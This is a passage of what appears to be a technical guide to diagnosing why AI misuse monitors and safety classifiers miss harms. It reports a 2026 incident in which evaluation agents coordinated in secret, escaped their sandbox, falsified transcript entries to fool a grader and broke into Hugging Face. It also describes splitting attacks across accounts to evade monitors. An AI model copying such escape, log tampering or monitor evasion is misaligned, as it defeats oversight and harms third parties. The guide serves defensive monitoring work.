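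You can check the reconstruction by running it through the same version of the judge and comparing scores. If the filter gave the password request 0.3 at the time and gives the rebuilt input 0.3 now, the reconstruction is probably right. If the new score is 0.8, the rebuilt input may contain something the filter never received. If the judge's scores vary between runs, a reliable comparison needs several runs.

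| What the records contain | Diagnosis so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No score for the item, but normal logs for other items | Probably a coverage failure | Find out which traffic skipped the component, and why |
| No logs at all for that period | Unknown | Look for server, network or billing records |
| A score, but a fault removed part of the input | A bug hid evidence from the judge | Fix the bug and run the component again |
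| A score below the threshold on the full intended view | Scoring failure or blind spot | Test the judge and the view separately |
| A score above the threshold, but no action in time | Response failure | Follow the alert to the person who should have acted |

A missing score is hard to interpret because the component may have run without saving its result. Counting helps here. Suppose the chatbot company's servers handled 1,000,000 messages in a day and the filter logged 970,000 scores. If the missing 30,000 are scattered evenly, the filter may be timing out under load. If they all came from the mobile app, the app's messages probably never reach the filter. (A company can also turn this comparison into a permanent alarm.)

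### OpenAI's monitors and the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a known flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package service hosted by OpenAI that was connected to the internet.

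OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both late in the month |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
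| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator access and took Artifactory offline |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted the tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 10–13 | Found leaked credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and made the link to Hugging Face |

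Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

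Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on these evaluations, which makes this a coverage failure. The evidence was often plain. For example, one agent reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

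OpenAI had deliberately turned off its blocking classifiers, because a classifier that stops an agent from hacking also stops the test from measuring how well the agent can hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI says it had aimed its reasoning monitors mainly at internal coding and less at research work. It now requires them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similarly extending monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

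OpenAI says its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that the agents' reasoning contained enough to raise an alarm. It is weaker evidence about what the monitors running in early July would have done, because OpenAI replayed the incident with a system it deployed afterwards. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on an incident it had already been adjusted to catch.

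The claim also lacks a false-positive rate. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. With 30,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% would produce 300 false alarms for staff to sort through. Küsters similarly objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record differs from raising workable alerts across millions of them.

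The same problem affects two other replays. OpenAI says its customer-facing classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks, so a classifier for hacking would presumably also flag an agent that stayed in its sandbox. OpenAI also ran auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the agents involved. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case. To show that it can tell a breakout from an ordinary test, OpenAI would also need results from agents that followed the rules.

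### The alert of June 27

OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running, but another of its safety components, a cybersecurity tool, raised an alert on June 27. It had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. On-call staff let the test continue after the alert.

The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. Until July 4 they used it to install their own scripts, which let them run commands on the service. OpenAI's staff discovered this only on July 5, eight days after the first alert, once the agents had caused an outage that set off another alert.

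For the cybersecurity tool, this was a response failure. The on-call review was also a safety component, so we can ask the same questions about its miss. The responders either knew about the administrator access and misjudged it, or lacked the most alarming piece of evidence. Either way, the test itself may have made the alert easy to dismiss, because a port sweep is less surprising from an agent told to hack something.

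The response to the July 5 incident is a clearer case of missing information, because the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. They fixed the flaw that gave the agents administrator access, removed the shared password and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The agents that carried it out started work on or after July 7 and used a different flaw in Artifactory. A proper investigation in late May or June would have had a better chance of preventing it, because OpenAI could have learned, before launching thousands more of its models, that they were cooperating in secret. An investigation might also have affected training. The model behind most of the attack had been trained while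 the original board and internet access were available, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels.

On June 27 the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Other responses fail because there are too few people to read the alerts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A better classifier would help that group little if it lengthened the queue.

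### Logs with gaps and false entries

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach also showed that logs can be unreliable when the monitored system can tamper with them. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained falsified actions, in which the transcript recorded one command but the agent had run another. The agents mistakenly believed an automated grader would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks honestly, and they wanted to fool it.

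The investigators found only falsifications that were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The AI classifier they searched with missed several cases they already knew about, so the true number is probably above 96.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Both are possible if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts.

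The agents' reasoning was more dependable than the record of their actions. They discussed the tampering openly in their chain of thought and showed little interest in altering that reasoning. The transcripts also contained the steps needed to set up a false entry. An engineer who suspects tampering can therefore compare the agent's plan, the actions recorded in its transcript, and the records of a separate system, such as a network log.

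Most of the transcripts also had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' sandboxes erased recent activity. To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. As in capture-recapture, this works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

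The check has the same weakness. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the main board. An agent that communicated only through another channel would appear in neither record, and the check would not reveal that it was missing. The first batch of about 285 transcripts was even narrower, because OpenAI had chosen it by searching for known signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked for more data and substantially revised their findings when they got it.

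The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of this material, and those agents were biased. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and so described malicious acts too kindly. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. A team that uses one model as both monitor and investigator should expect it to make some of the same mistakes in both roles.

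The agents might have been able to alter the message board's history. By July 19 they had administrator access to a cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI didn't copy the board for the investigators until July 20. Wijk and colleagues think major changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The safest arrangement is to copy each log entry, as soon as the system writes it, to a place where the monitored agents can't change or delete it.

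### Anthropic's contractor traffic

Anthropic's classifiers didn't log the 133 million contractor exchanges that went unfiltered over eleven months. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the system didn't send flagged traffic to reviewers either. An engineer who searched the logs for alerts would have found none, just as if there had been no misuse.

The gap mattered because the contractors were not well screened. Outside vendors vetted them, and the Risk Report says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

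Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search for misses afterwards. It used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message a person had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
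| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Anthropic staff read these 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could be used for both good and harm. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The result is reassuring about the 62, since staff read every one. It is weaker evidence about the red-teaming group. If 1 in 10 of those transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have contained none about 4% of the time. Red-teaming is also the job that Anthropic says an attacker could have obtained, so a conversation labeled "red-teaming" was not necessarily innocent.

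The review could also have missed harms that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. The model searched what people had typed, not the answers they received, and a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer, as the riddles about "winter's breath" did. It might also have missed a person who spread a project over many conversations. If Anthropic knows how many of the red-teaming exercises asked for dangerous biology, it could estimate the search's recall from the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. That estimate would probably be too high, because real attackers may be subtler than red-teamers.

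In its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". To look for such issues, a company needs a list of every route by which people and programs reach its models. It should build the list from the model servers' request records, because the classifiers' logs would leave out any route the classifiers don't cover.

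## Giving a stronger judge the same input

Sometimes the logs show that a component ran, received everything its design allowed and still gave a harmful item a low score. The stronger-judge test helps show whether this was a scoring failure or a blind spot by giving a stronger judge the same input. If that judge can tell the missed harm from innocent items, the input contained the evidence and the miss was a scoring failure.

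### Preparing the test

The engineer saves the exact input that reached the original judge, including any cuts or summaries, and gives every new judge only that input. It is easy to give a new judge extra information by accident. An expert who opens the case in the company's usual review tool may see the account's history beside the message, and an AI judge with web search can look up facts that the original judge never had.

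The team then mixes the misses with innocent messages to see how unusual each miss's score is. If none of 300 randomly chosen innocent messages scores as high as a miss, then probably fewer than 1% of all innocent messages do, because if 1% did, a sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. Adding innocent messages on the same subject, such as developers' questions about login pages, helps catch a judge that merely reacts to the word "password". The team should count these separately, since they would exaggerate the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

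No judge should know which items led to harm. An incident number in the text can reveal this, and so can the wording of the question. For example, asking an AI judge how the attacker fooled the filter reveals that there was an attacker.

Judges in a stronger-judge test also need a "can't tell" option, or they will answer "innocent" when the evidence is missing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a language model to sort other models' replies into categories. To check this classifier, an AI assistant labeled 60 replies and the author labeled 20 of the same replies, both without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier agreed with them 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position. But when a model had misunderstood the question, the classifier still put its reply in one of the available categories.

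### From the original judge to a panel of experts

It makes sense to make one change at a time, starting with the easiest. If a larger model with a longer policy catches what the first judge missed, the team won't know whether the model or the policy made the difference.

The first step is to rerun the original judge, perhaps 20 times, to measure its random variation. If the chatbot company's filter scores the password request between 0.25 and 0.35 every time, random variation doesn't explain the miss. Another missed message might cross the 0.5 threshold in 6 runs out of 20, so the filter catches it about 30% of the time. If the runs are independent, an attacker who sends that message five times gets it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

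Next, the engineer tries a range of thresholds and records which misses each one would catch and how many innocent items it would flag. This needs only the original judge's scores.

A stronger model with the same instructions is worth trying only after that. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, so more powerful models can catch subtler problems. For example, a small classifier may not recognize the trade name of a dangerous chemical, while a larger model does. The engineer should read the new judge's raw output as well as its score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers and found that two sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of classifying the request.

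More reasoning time is a separate change. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gave a range of judges the same 7,232 prompts. It ran IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 twice with identical criteria, once answering immediately and once reasoning first, so any difference between those two runs comes from the reasoning. (NVIDIA, which makes several of the judges in the comparison, was a partner in the work.)

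The fifth step is to rewrite the policy, the written definition of what counts as harm. Some judges accept a new policy with each request, so the team can test one without retraining the judge. However, someone who has studied the miss may write the policy to catch that particular case. A rule against web forms that email their contents would flag the phishing question, but it would also flag every web developer who asks the same thing. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. After a miss it is too late for that, but someone who hasn't seen the case can still write the new policy.

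Finally, several human experts read the items separately. They are slow and expensive, so they may review only a few dozen misses mixed with a few hundred harmless items. A model may notice patterns that people overlook, so the experts' performance isn't an upper limit on what a judge can do.

Trying many judges also makes it more likely that one will flag the missed request by luck. If ten judges each independently flag 1% of innocent items, the chance that at least one flags a given innocent item is about 10%. A success therefore needs confirmation, for example by running the successful judge on new variations of the missed request and on innocent items it hasn't scored before.

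### Three kinds of scoring failure

A judge can rank a harmful item above almost every innocent one and still miss it because the threshold is too high. It can also miss the item by ranking it among innocent ones, or by correctly applying a policy that doesn't define the item as harm.

Raw scores don't show which of these happened, because 0.4 from one judge may mean something different from 0.4 from another. A better measure is the share of innocent items that score at least as high as the miss, which is the false-positive rate the company would have to accept to catch the miss. The table gives invented results for the chatbot company, which can accept a rate of 1%.

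| Missed message | Original judge | Stronger judge, same policy | Stronger judge, new policy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a program that hides from antivirus software | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Threshold too high |
| Asks for a bank login page that forwards passwords | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Ranked wrongly |
| Asks for fifty fake reviews of a restaurant | 30% | 35% | 0.3% | Policy left it out |
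| Asks how to make a web form send email | 60% | 55% | 55% | Possible blind spot |

The company could catch the antivirus request by lowering its threshold. Lowering it far enough to catch the password request would flag 2% of innocent messages, twice the company's limit. A company willing to accept 3% could catch both just by lowering its threshold, so the distinction between the first two failures depends on how many false alarms a company can accept.

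The fake reviews look like a blind spot until the policy changes. A stronger judge gives the same result, because both judges correctly conclude that the old policy covers hacking and stolen credentials but not reviews. If the judge explains its decision, the explanation can help identify the cause. "This asks for fake reviews, which the policy does not cover" indicates a gap in the policy, whereas "this is a normal request from a restaurant owner" suggests that the judge misread the message.

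Instructions can cause the same pattern when the policy is fine. For example, the prompt-injection monitor did far better once it was told to rate actions instead of intentions.

### Ceiling analysis

Many safety components have several parts. Before language models became common, engineers already used a method called ceiling analysis to find the weak part of a system. They replace one part's output with a perfect answer, run the rest of the system as usual and measure how much the final result improves. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng taught the method in a course lecture, *Ceiling Analysis*, using a system that reads text in photographs. The aim was to stop teams from spending months on a part that barely affects the final result.

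Ng's Stanford slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give an invented example in which a face-recognition system is right 85% of the time. Removing the background perfectly raises that to only 85.1%, so a team that spent a year on it would gain almost nothing. Then adding perfect face detection raises accuracy to 91%, and adding perfect eye location raises it to 95%.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a real system that captions images. One part listed the objects and activities in an image, a language model turned the list into candidate captions, and a third part chose the best caption. Paid workers corrected the output of each part in turn. Correcting the first part's output improved the system by 18%, the second's by 3% and the third's by 27%. This surprised the designers, who had expected the first part to matter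 more than the third.

The workers who corrected the language model's captions didn't see the image, because the model wasn't given it either. The stronger-judge test likewise gives the stronger judge only the input that the original judge had.

Nushi and colleagues also found that correcting one part could make the whole system worse. In one case they removed "computer" from the list of things in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. A safety component can have a similar problem if engineers replace the judge but keep a threshold they tuned for the old one. When two parts depend closely on each other, fixing either one alone can also do nothing, so Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of fixes.

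Suppose the chatbot company uses one model to summarize long conversations and another to judge the summaries, and together they catch 60 of 100 known harms. When careful people write the summaries instead, the same judge catches 85. Also replacing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones brings the total to 100. The summaries account for 25 of the 40 misses, so they are the better place to start.

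The final 15 are harder to interpret. A "perfect" verdict is the right answer copied from the records, so correcting the last part of any system brings it to 100%, whether or not a real judge could reach the same verdict from the summary. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Ng suggests a better comparison for a self-driving car. To assess the software that plans the car's path, an engineer gives a person the same list of cars and pedestrians that the software receives, without the camera images. If the person does no better than the software, and people who see the images do much better, Ng concludes that the software's inputs "do not contain enough information."

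Ng's book also describes cases where an error can be attributed to either of two parts of a system. In one example, the first part crops a photo to the cat and the second identifies the breed. A bad crop may still show enough of the cat for an expert to name the breed. In Ng's formal test, a team redraws the crop by hand and attributes the error to the cropping if the second part then succeeds. Under the stronger-judge test, the team would attribute the same error to the second part, because the expert succeeded with the bad crop. Both results are correct, and the team can choose the easier repair.

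### Anthropic's self-assessment study

A strong judge can take too much compute to run on everything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

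With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they aren't recall in the usual sense. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800. Self-assessment finds 78% of those, or 624, plus some unknown number of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

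The remaining 22% test self-assessment against a stronger judge. If the stronger classifier read the same conversations, the ones it judged correctly were scoring failures, and self-assessment was right not to flag any that it got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Some of these gains probably came from better judgment. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its existing classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or extra training, but a company usually picks small, cheap models for checks that run on every message.

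The new judge also received the whole conversation, including Claude's replies. If the older classifiers received less, some of the misuse they missed was in their blind spots, and a better judge with the same narrow input wouldn't have found it. To separate the effect of better judgment from the effect of more input, Anthropic could give the older classifiers the whole conversation and give Claude only what the older classifiers received. If Claude still caught the misuse from the narrower input, the gain came from better judgment.

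The best evidence that the failures come from poor judgment rather than missing context is that self-assessment improves as the models become more capable. Each model can read its whole conversation, so a more capable model gains no extra context. But the comparison isolates judgment only if all the models assess the same conversations, because a newer model may attract different users and give different answers.

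O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude is judging an exchange in which it took part. If an attacker's prompt persuaded the model to help, the same prompt may persuade it that the help was harmless. A separate classifier may understand less, but it took no part in the exchange. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't override. When the panel diagnoses a miss, it should include at least one model from a different family, working in a fresh session.

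### Judges that have read about the incident

Keeping the outcome out of the input doesn't help if the judge learned it in training. The training data for a model trained in late 2026 may include dozens of articles about the Hugging Face breach. If that model flags a transcript in which an agent uses a leaked Hugging Face token, it may be recognizing the incident. The judge needs general knowledge, such as what a leaked token is, and using it is fair, but the monitors running in July could not have had information about how the breach ended.

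Young's results suggest how large such an effect might be. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate of the ten classifiers overall, was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the classifiers' training data. The public prompts may also have been easier, because many of the new ones disguised harmful requests as business or research, so difficulty may account for part of the 57-point drop.

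The simplest precaution is to use a judge whose training ended before the incident. That may rule out the strongest models, in which case the engineer can change the identifying details and see whether the score stays the same. The replacements have to preserve the evidence. Changing "Hugging Face" to the name of another outside company is fine, but changing it to "the test server" would remove the fact that the agent was attacking a third party. If the score falls even though the evidence is preserved, the judge was probably relying on its memory of the incident.

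### When every judge calls the item innocent

A single confirmed success by a stronger judge shows that the input contained the evidence. Failure is harder to interpret, because another judge might still succeed. If a stronger model, a better policy and a panel of experts all rate the missed item as innocent, an architectural blind spot is likely but not proved.

Several judges may fail for the same reason. Suppose an engineer thinks a miss is equally likely to be a blind spot or a scoring failure, and that each of five judges has a 20% chance of overlooking evidence that is in the input. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook it only 0.03% of the time, so five failures make a blind spot almost certain. But models often learn from similar data, so their mistakes may not be independent. If all five overlook the same evidence 10% of the time, five failures raise the probability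 of a blind spot to only about 91%.

Such shared weaknesses do occur. Detection rates on Young's new prompts ranged from 3% to 50%, although the experts who labeled the prompts agreed closely on which were harmful (kappa of 0.89). If the experts could recognize the harm from the text alone, the misses were scoring failures, though Young calls the results "systematic blind spots". The experts did have an easier job than a live filter, because 135 of the 145 prompts were harmful. Young also singled out prompts that at least seven of the ten classifiers got wrong, and an engineer who had tested only those seven might have concluded that no judge could do better.

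After the blind readings, the engineer can tell an expert what happened and ask which words in the original input gave the attacker away. The expert will nearly always find something in hindsight, so the answer proves nothing by itself. To test it, the engineer adds the clue to the judge's policy and runs the judge on new harmful and innocent items. If the clue separates them, the evidence was in the input and every judge had missed it. If the clue appears just as often in innocent items, a blind spot becomes more likely, and the next step is to try giving the judge more information.

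## Giving the same judge more information

The wider-view test gives the original judge information that it didn't receive the first time. In the invented phishing case, the chatbot company would rerun the same filter on the web-form question with the account's requests for the copied login page and the password email attached. If the filter can now distinguish that question from the same question asked by ordinary web developers, the added sessions contained the evidence it needed.

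Success with more information doesn't prove that the original view was too narrow. A weak judge may recognize the bank-password request only after reading the user's whole history, even though an expert would have recognized it from the message alone, so it makes sense to run the wider-view test and the stronger-judge test on the same misses.

### Adding one layer at a time

| Added layer | Evidence it might contain |
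|---|---|
| Earlier messages in the conversation | A request from before the point where the judge's input began |
| The model's reply | Harmful instructions in answer to a vague question |
| The model's reasoning | A plan to use a stolen password |
| Results from tools | A response from another company's server |
| The account's other sessions | The rest of a phishing kit |
| Related accounts | Parts of one job requested under several names |
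| Outside facts | Whether the bank really hired the user |

As with changes to the judge, the engineer learns more by adding the layers one at a time, though the order matters. If the reply and the reasoning both reveal the same plan, only the one added first will appear to help. Seven layers allow 2⁷, or 128, combinations, which is too many for most teams to test. The engineer can run fewer tests by adding each layer alone to the original view, then removing each layer alone from the full view. A layer that helps when added but makes no difference when removed probably duplicates another one.

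Every layer must contain only information that existed when the component made its decision. An account record exported today may include a later ban or a complaint from the bank, and either would reveal the answer. If the user asked the web-form question first, the history should be empty.

The judge's instructions have to stay the same too. Adding "Look for jobs split across sessions" gives the judge a new policy, which might change the results even with no earlier sessions attached. The team can instead put a neutral sentence, such as "earlier sessions may follow", in every run. Guan, Wang and colleagues take similar care in *Monitoring Monitorability* when they test whether a monitor can tell that a hint changed a model's answer. They tell the monitor that the model received the hint even when it didn't, so the monitor's prompts differ only in what the model produced.

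### Innocent cases need the same layers

Extra information often shifts the scores of harmful and innocent items alike. Suppose the account history raises the share of old misses that the filter catches from 6% to 60%, but also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The team then raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is back at 1%, and the filter catches 48% of the old misses. The other 12 points came from the general rise in scores.

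To find that threshold, the team has to give innocent items their own histories, replies and tool results. Otherwise the judge could separate the two groups just by whether an item came with a history. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports this kind of flaw in CoSafe, a collection of conversations for testing safety checks. Every harmful session had three user turns and every innocent session had one, so a program that only counted turns could separate them perfectly.

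Mishra and colleagues built a new set of sessions, each with eight user turns, and paired every harmful session with an innocent one on the same topic. Some pairs still differed in ways that weren't planned. The harmful sessions in these pairs collected personal details about a fictional target, while the innocent ones were about famous people such as Marie Curie. The software found more names and places in the innocent sessions, so a signal meant to rise with risk was higher for them than for the harmful ones.

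For the phishing case, good twins would be web developers who worked on login pages, wrote customer emails and asked about forms in separate sessions. They show whether the judge has recognized a phishing kit or just frequent mentions of passwords. As in the stronger-judge test, the team also needs a random sample of ordinary accounts to measure the false-positive rate.

### Irrelevant context as a control

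Adding text that contains no evidence can change a judge's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and gave them to five safety classifiers. The passages were harmless and the requests didn't change, so the verdicts shouldn't have changed. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, 72% of them from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

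The length of the added text was probably not the main cause, because a single passage caused most of the degradation and further passages added little. Randomly picked passages changed fewer verdicts on requests than relevant ones did for three of the classifiers, but more for the other two. Because the effect varies by classifier, a team has to measure the distraction with its own judge rather than rely on someone else's estimate.

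The control is to attach irrelevant material of the same length, such as sessions from an unrelated innocent account. If the irrelevant sessions raise recall almost as much as the real ones, the judge is reacting to the presence of a history rather than its contents. If they lower recall, the extra text is interfering with detection, and the real history contributes more than a before-and-after comparison suggests.

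The results of She and colleagues also show a weakness in testing only on misses. The original component caught none of them, so no change can look worse. Suppose the company has 200 misses and 800 harms that the filter caught. If the wider view catches 84 more of the misses than a plain rerun but loses 40 of the earlier catches, the net gain is 44. The engineer should also test the wider view on the harms that the filter caught.

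### The agent's reasoning and activations

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the reasoning layer by giving one monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, the same agents' actions and final answers, their reasoning alone, or everything. The reasoning alone was far more useful than the actions and answers, and the full record was usually best. One set of tests gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. In one example, the agent openly considered a trick in its reasoning. In another, the agent cheated and told the user it had made the fix, but its reasoning showed no sign of the cheating, so even this layer can lack the evidence.

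More information helps only if the judge can use it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons in French and a monitor that doesn't understand French. Showing the monitor that reasoning wouldn't help, even though it might contain all the evidence. They also found that a weak monitor gained more from extra thinking time when it could read the agent's reasoning. Improving the judge and giving it more information can therefore reinforce each other, and testing each change separately may understate their combined effect.

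Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Developers hope that activations reveal things the model doesn't write down. Comparing such a monitor with one that reads text can't show whether they do, because the comparison changes both the judge and the information.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the information nearly fixed. They showed models anecdotes from online forums, asked whether the writer was in the wrong, and included a hint from the user. Monitors then predicted whether the hint had changed the model's answer. One monitor used activations from the original run. Others used activations from the same model after it had processed a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an extra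 instruction at the start.

Across four models, the monitors with the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98 at ranking changed answers above unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance. Those with the reformatted conversation scored 0.95 to 0.97, and those with the paraphrase scored 0.87 to 0.91. Access to the original computation raised the score by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so nearly all of the performance came from information that was also in the conversation's text. The advantage was often larger when rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint mattered. Without these controls, an engineer might have attributed the whole score to hidden evidence in the original run.

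### Attacks split across many accounts

Brown and colleagues, whose monitor groups related conversations from different accounts, also measured how badly an ordinary monitor does without that grouping. In their attack, a supervising model receives a hacking task, divides it into narrow jobs that it describes as routine engineering, and gives each job to a separate agent that doesn't know the overall aim. The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard tasks alone but about 37% of them when it directed stronger agents this way. The monitor reads only the agents' conversations, not the supervisor's plan.

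Brown and colleagues then kept the monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, and its instructions fixed and changed the attack. When the attacker split the task into steps within one conversation, the monitor caught almost every attempt at a modest false-positive rate. When the attacker spread the steps over separate conversations, the monitor caught about 20%. Because the monitor was the same, most of the drop probably came from how little of the task each conversation contained, though the attacks may also have differed in how well they disguised each step.

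The grouping monitor works in several stages:

1. The ordinary monitor scores each new request.
2. A second program converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, gpt-4.1-mini reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together.
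4. It then allows or refuses the request.

With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, depending on its settings, at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. (The 75.0% isn't comparable with the 20% above, because the tasks and the innocent traffic were different.)

Brown and colleagues conclude that the grouping monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, though their published figures don't show this clearly. The monitor led by at least 6 points with ten innocent conversations per harmful one, and by about 11 points with a hundred, but the false-positive rates differed. The figures do show that catching a similar share of attacks meant flagging more innocent conversations. At the lower volume, a setting that caught 81.1% of attacks flagged 2.35% of innocent conversations,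 while catching 85.0% at the higher volume meant flagging 4.30%. This is probably because more traffic includes more innocent conversations that resemble pieces of an attack, and these get clustered with them. A real service may have far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one.

This is close to a wider-view test, but the judge's instructions changed along with its view. The instructions for reading a cluster warn that attackers may split a task across accounts and tell the judge to weigh matching evidence from different sessions heavily. To separate the two effects, an engineer could give the judge those instructions with a single conversation, and again with a group of conversations from unrelated accounts.

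Two months of deliberate attacks on the monitor provide some evidence that the amount of text alone did not cause the flags. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Inside a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but levelled off after about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It should have kept rising if more text were enough to cause flags. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because the attackers chose what to write.

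The same exercise revealed a blind spot in the wider view. Attackers could rename files or change vocabulary to scatter the pieces of one attack over several clusters, so the judge didn't receive them together. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to several related clusters instead of one. When a wider view fails, the engineer should therefore check which material reached the judge, since the selection step may have left out the important part.

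### The 2025 espionage campaign

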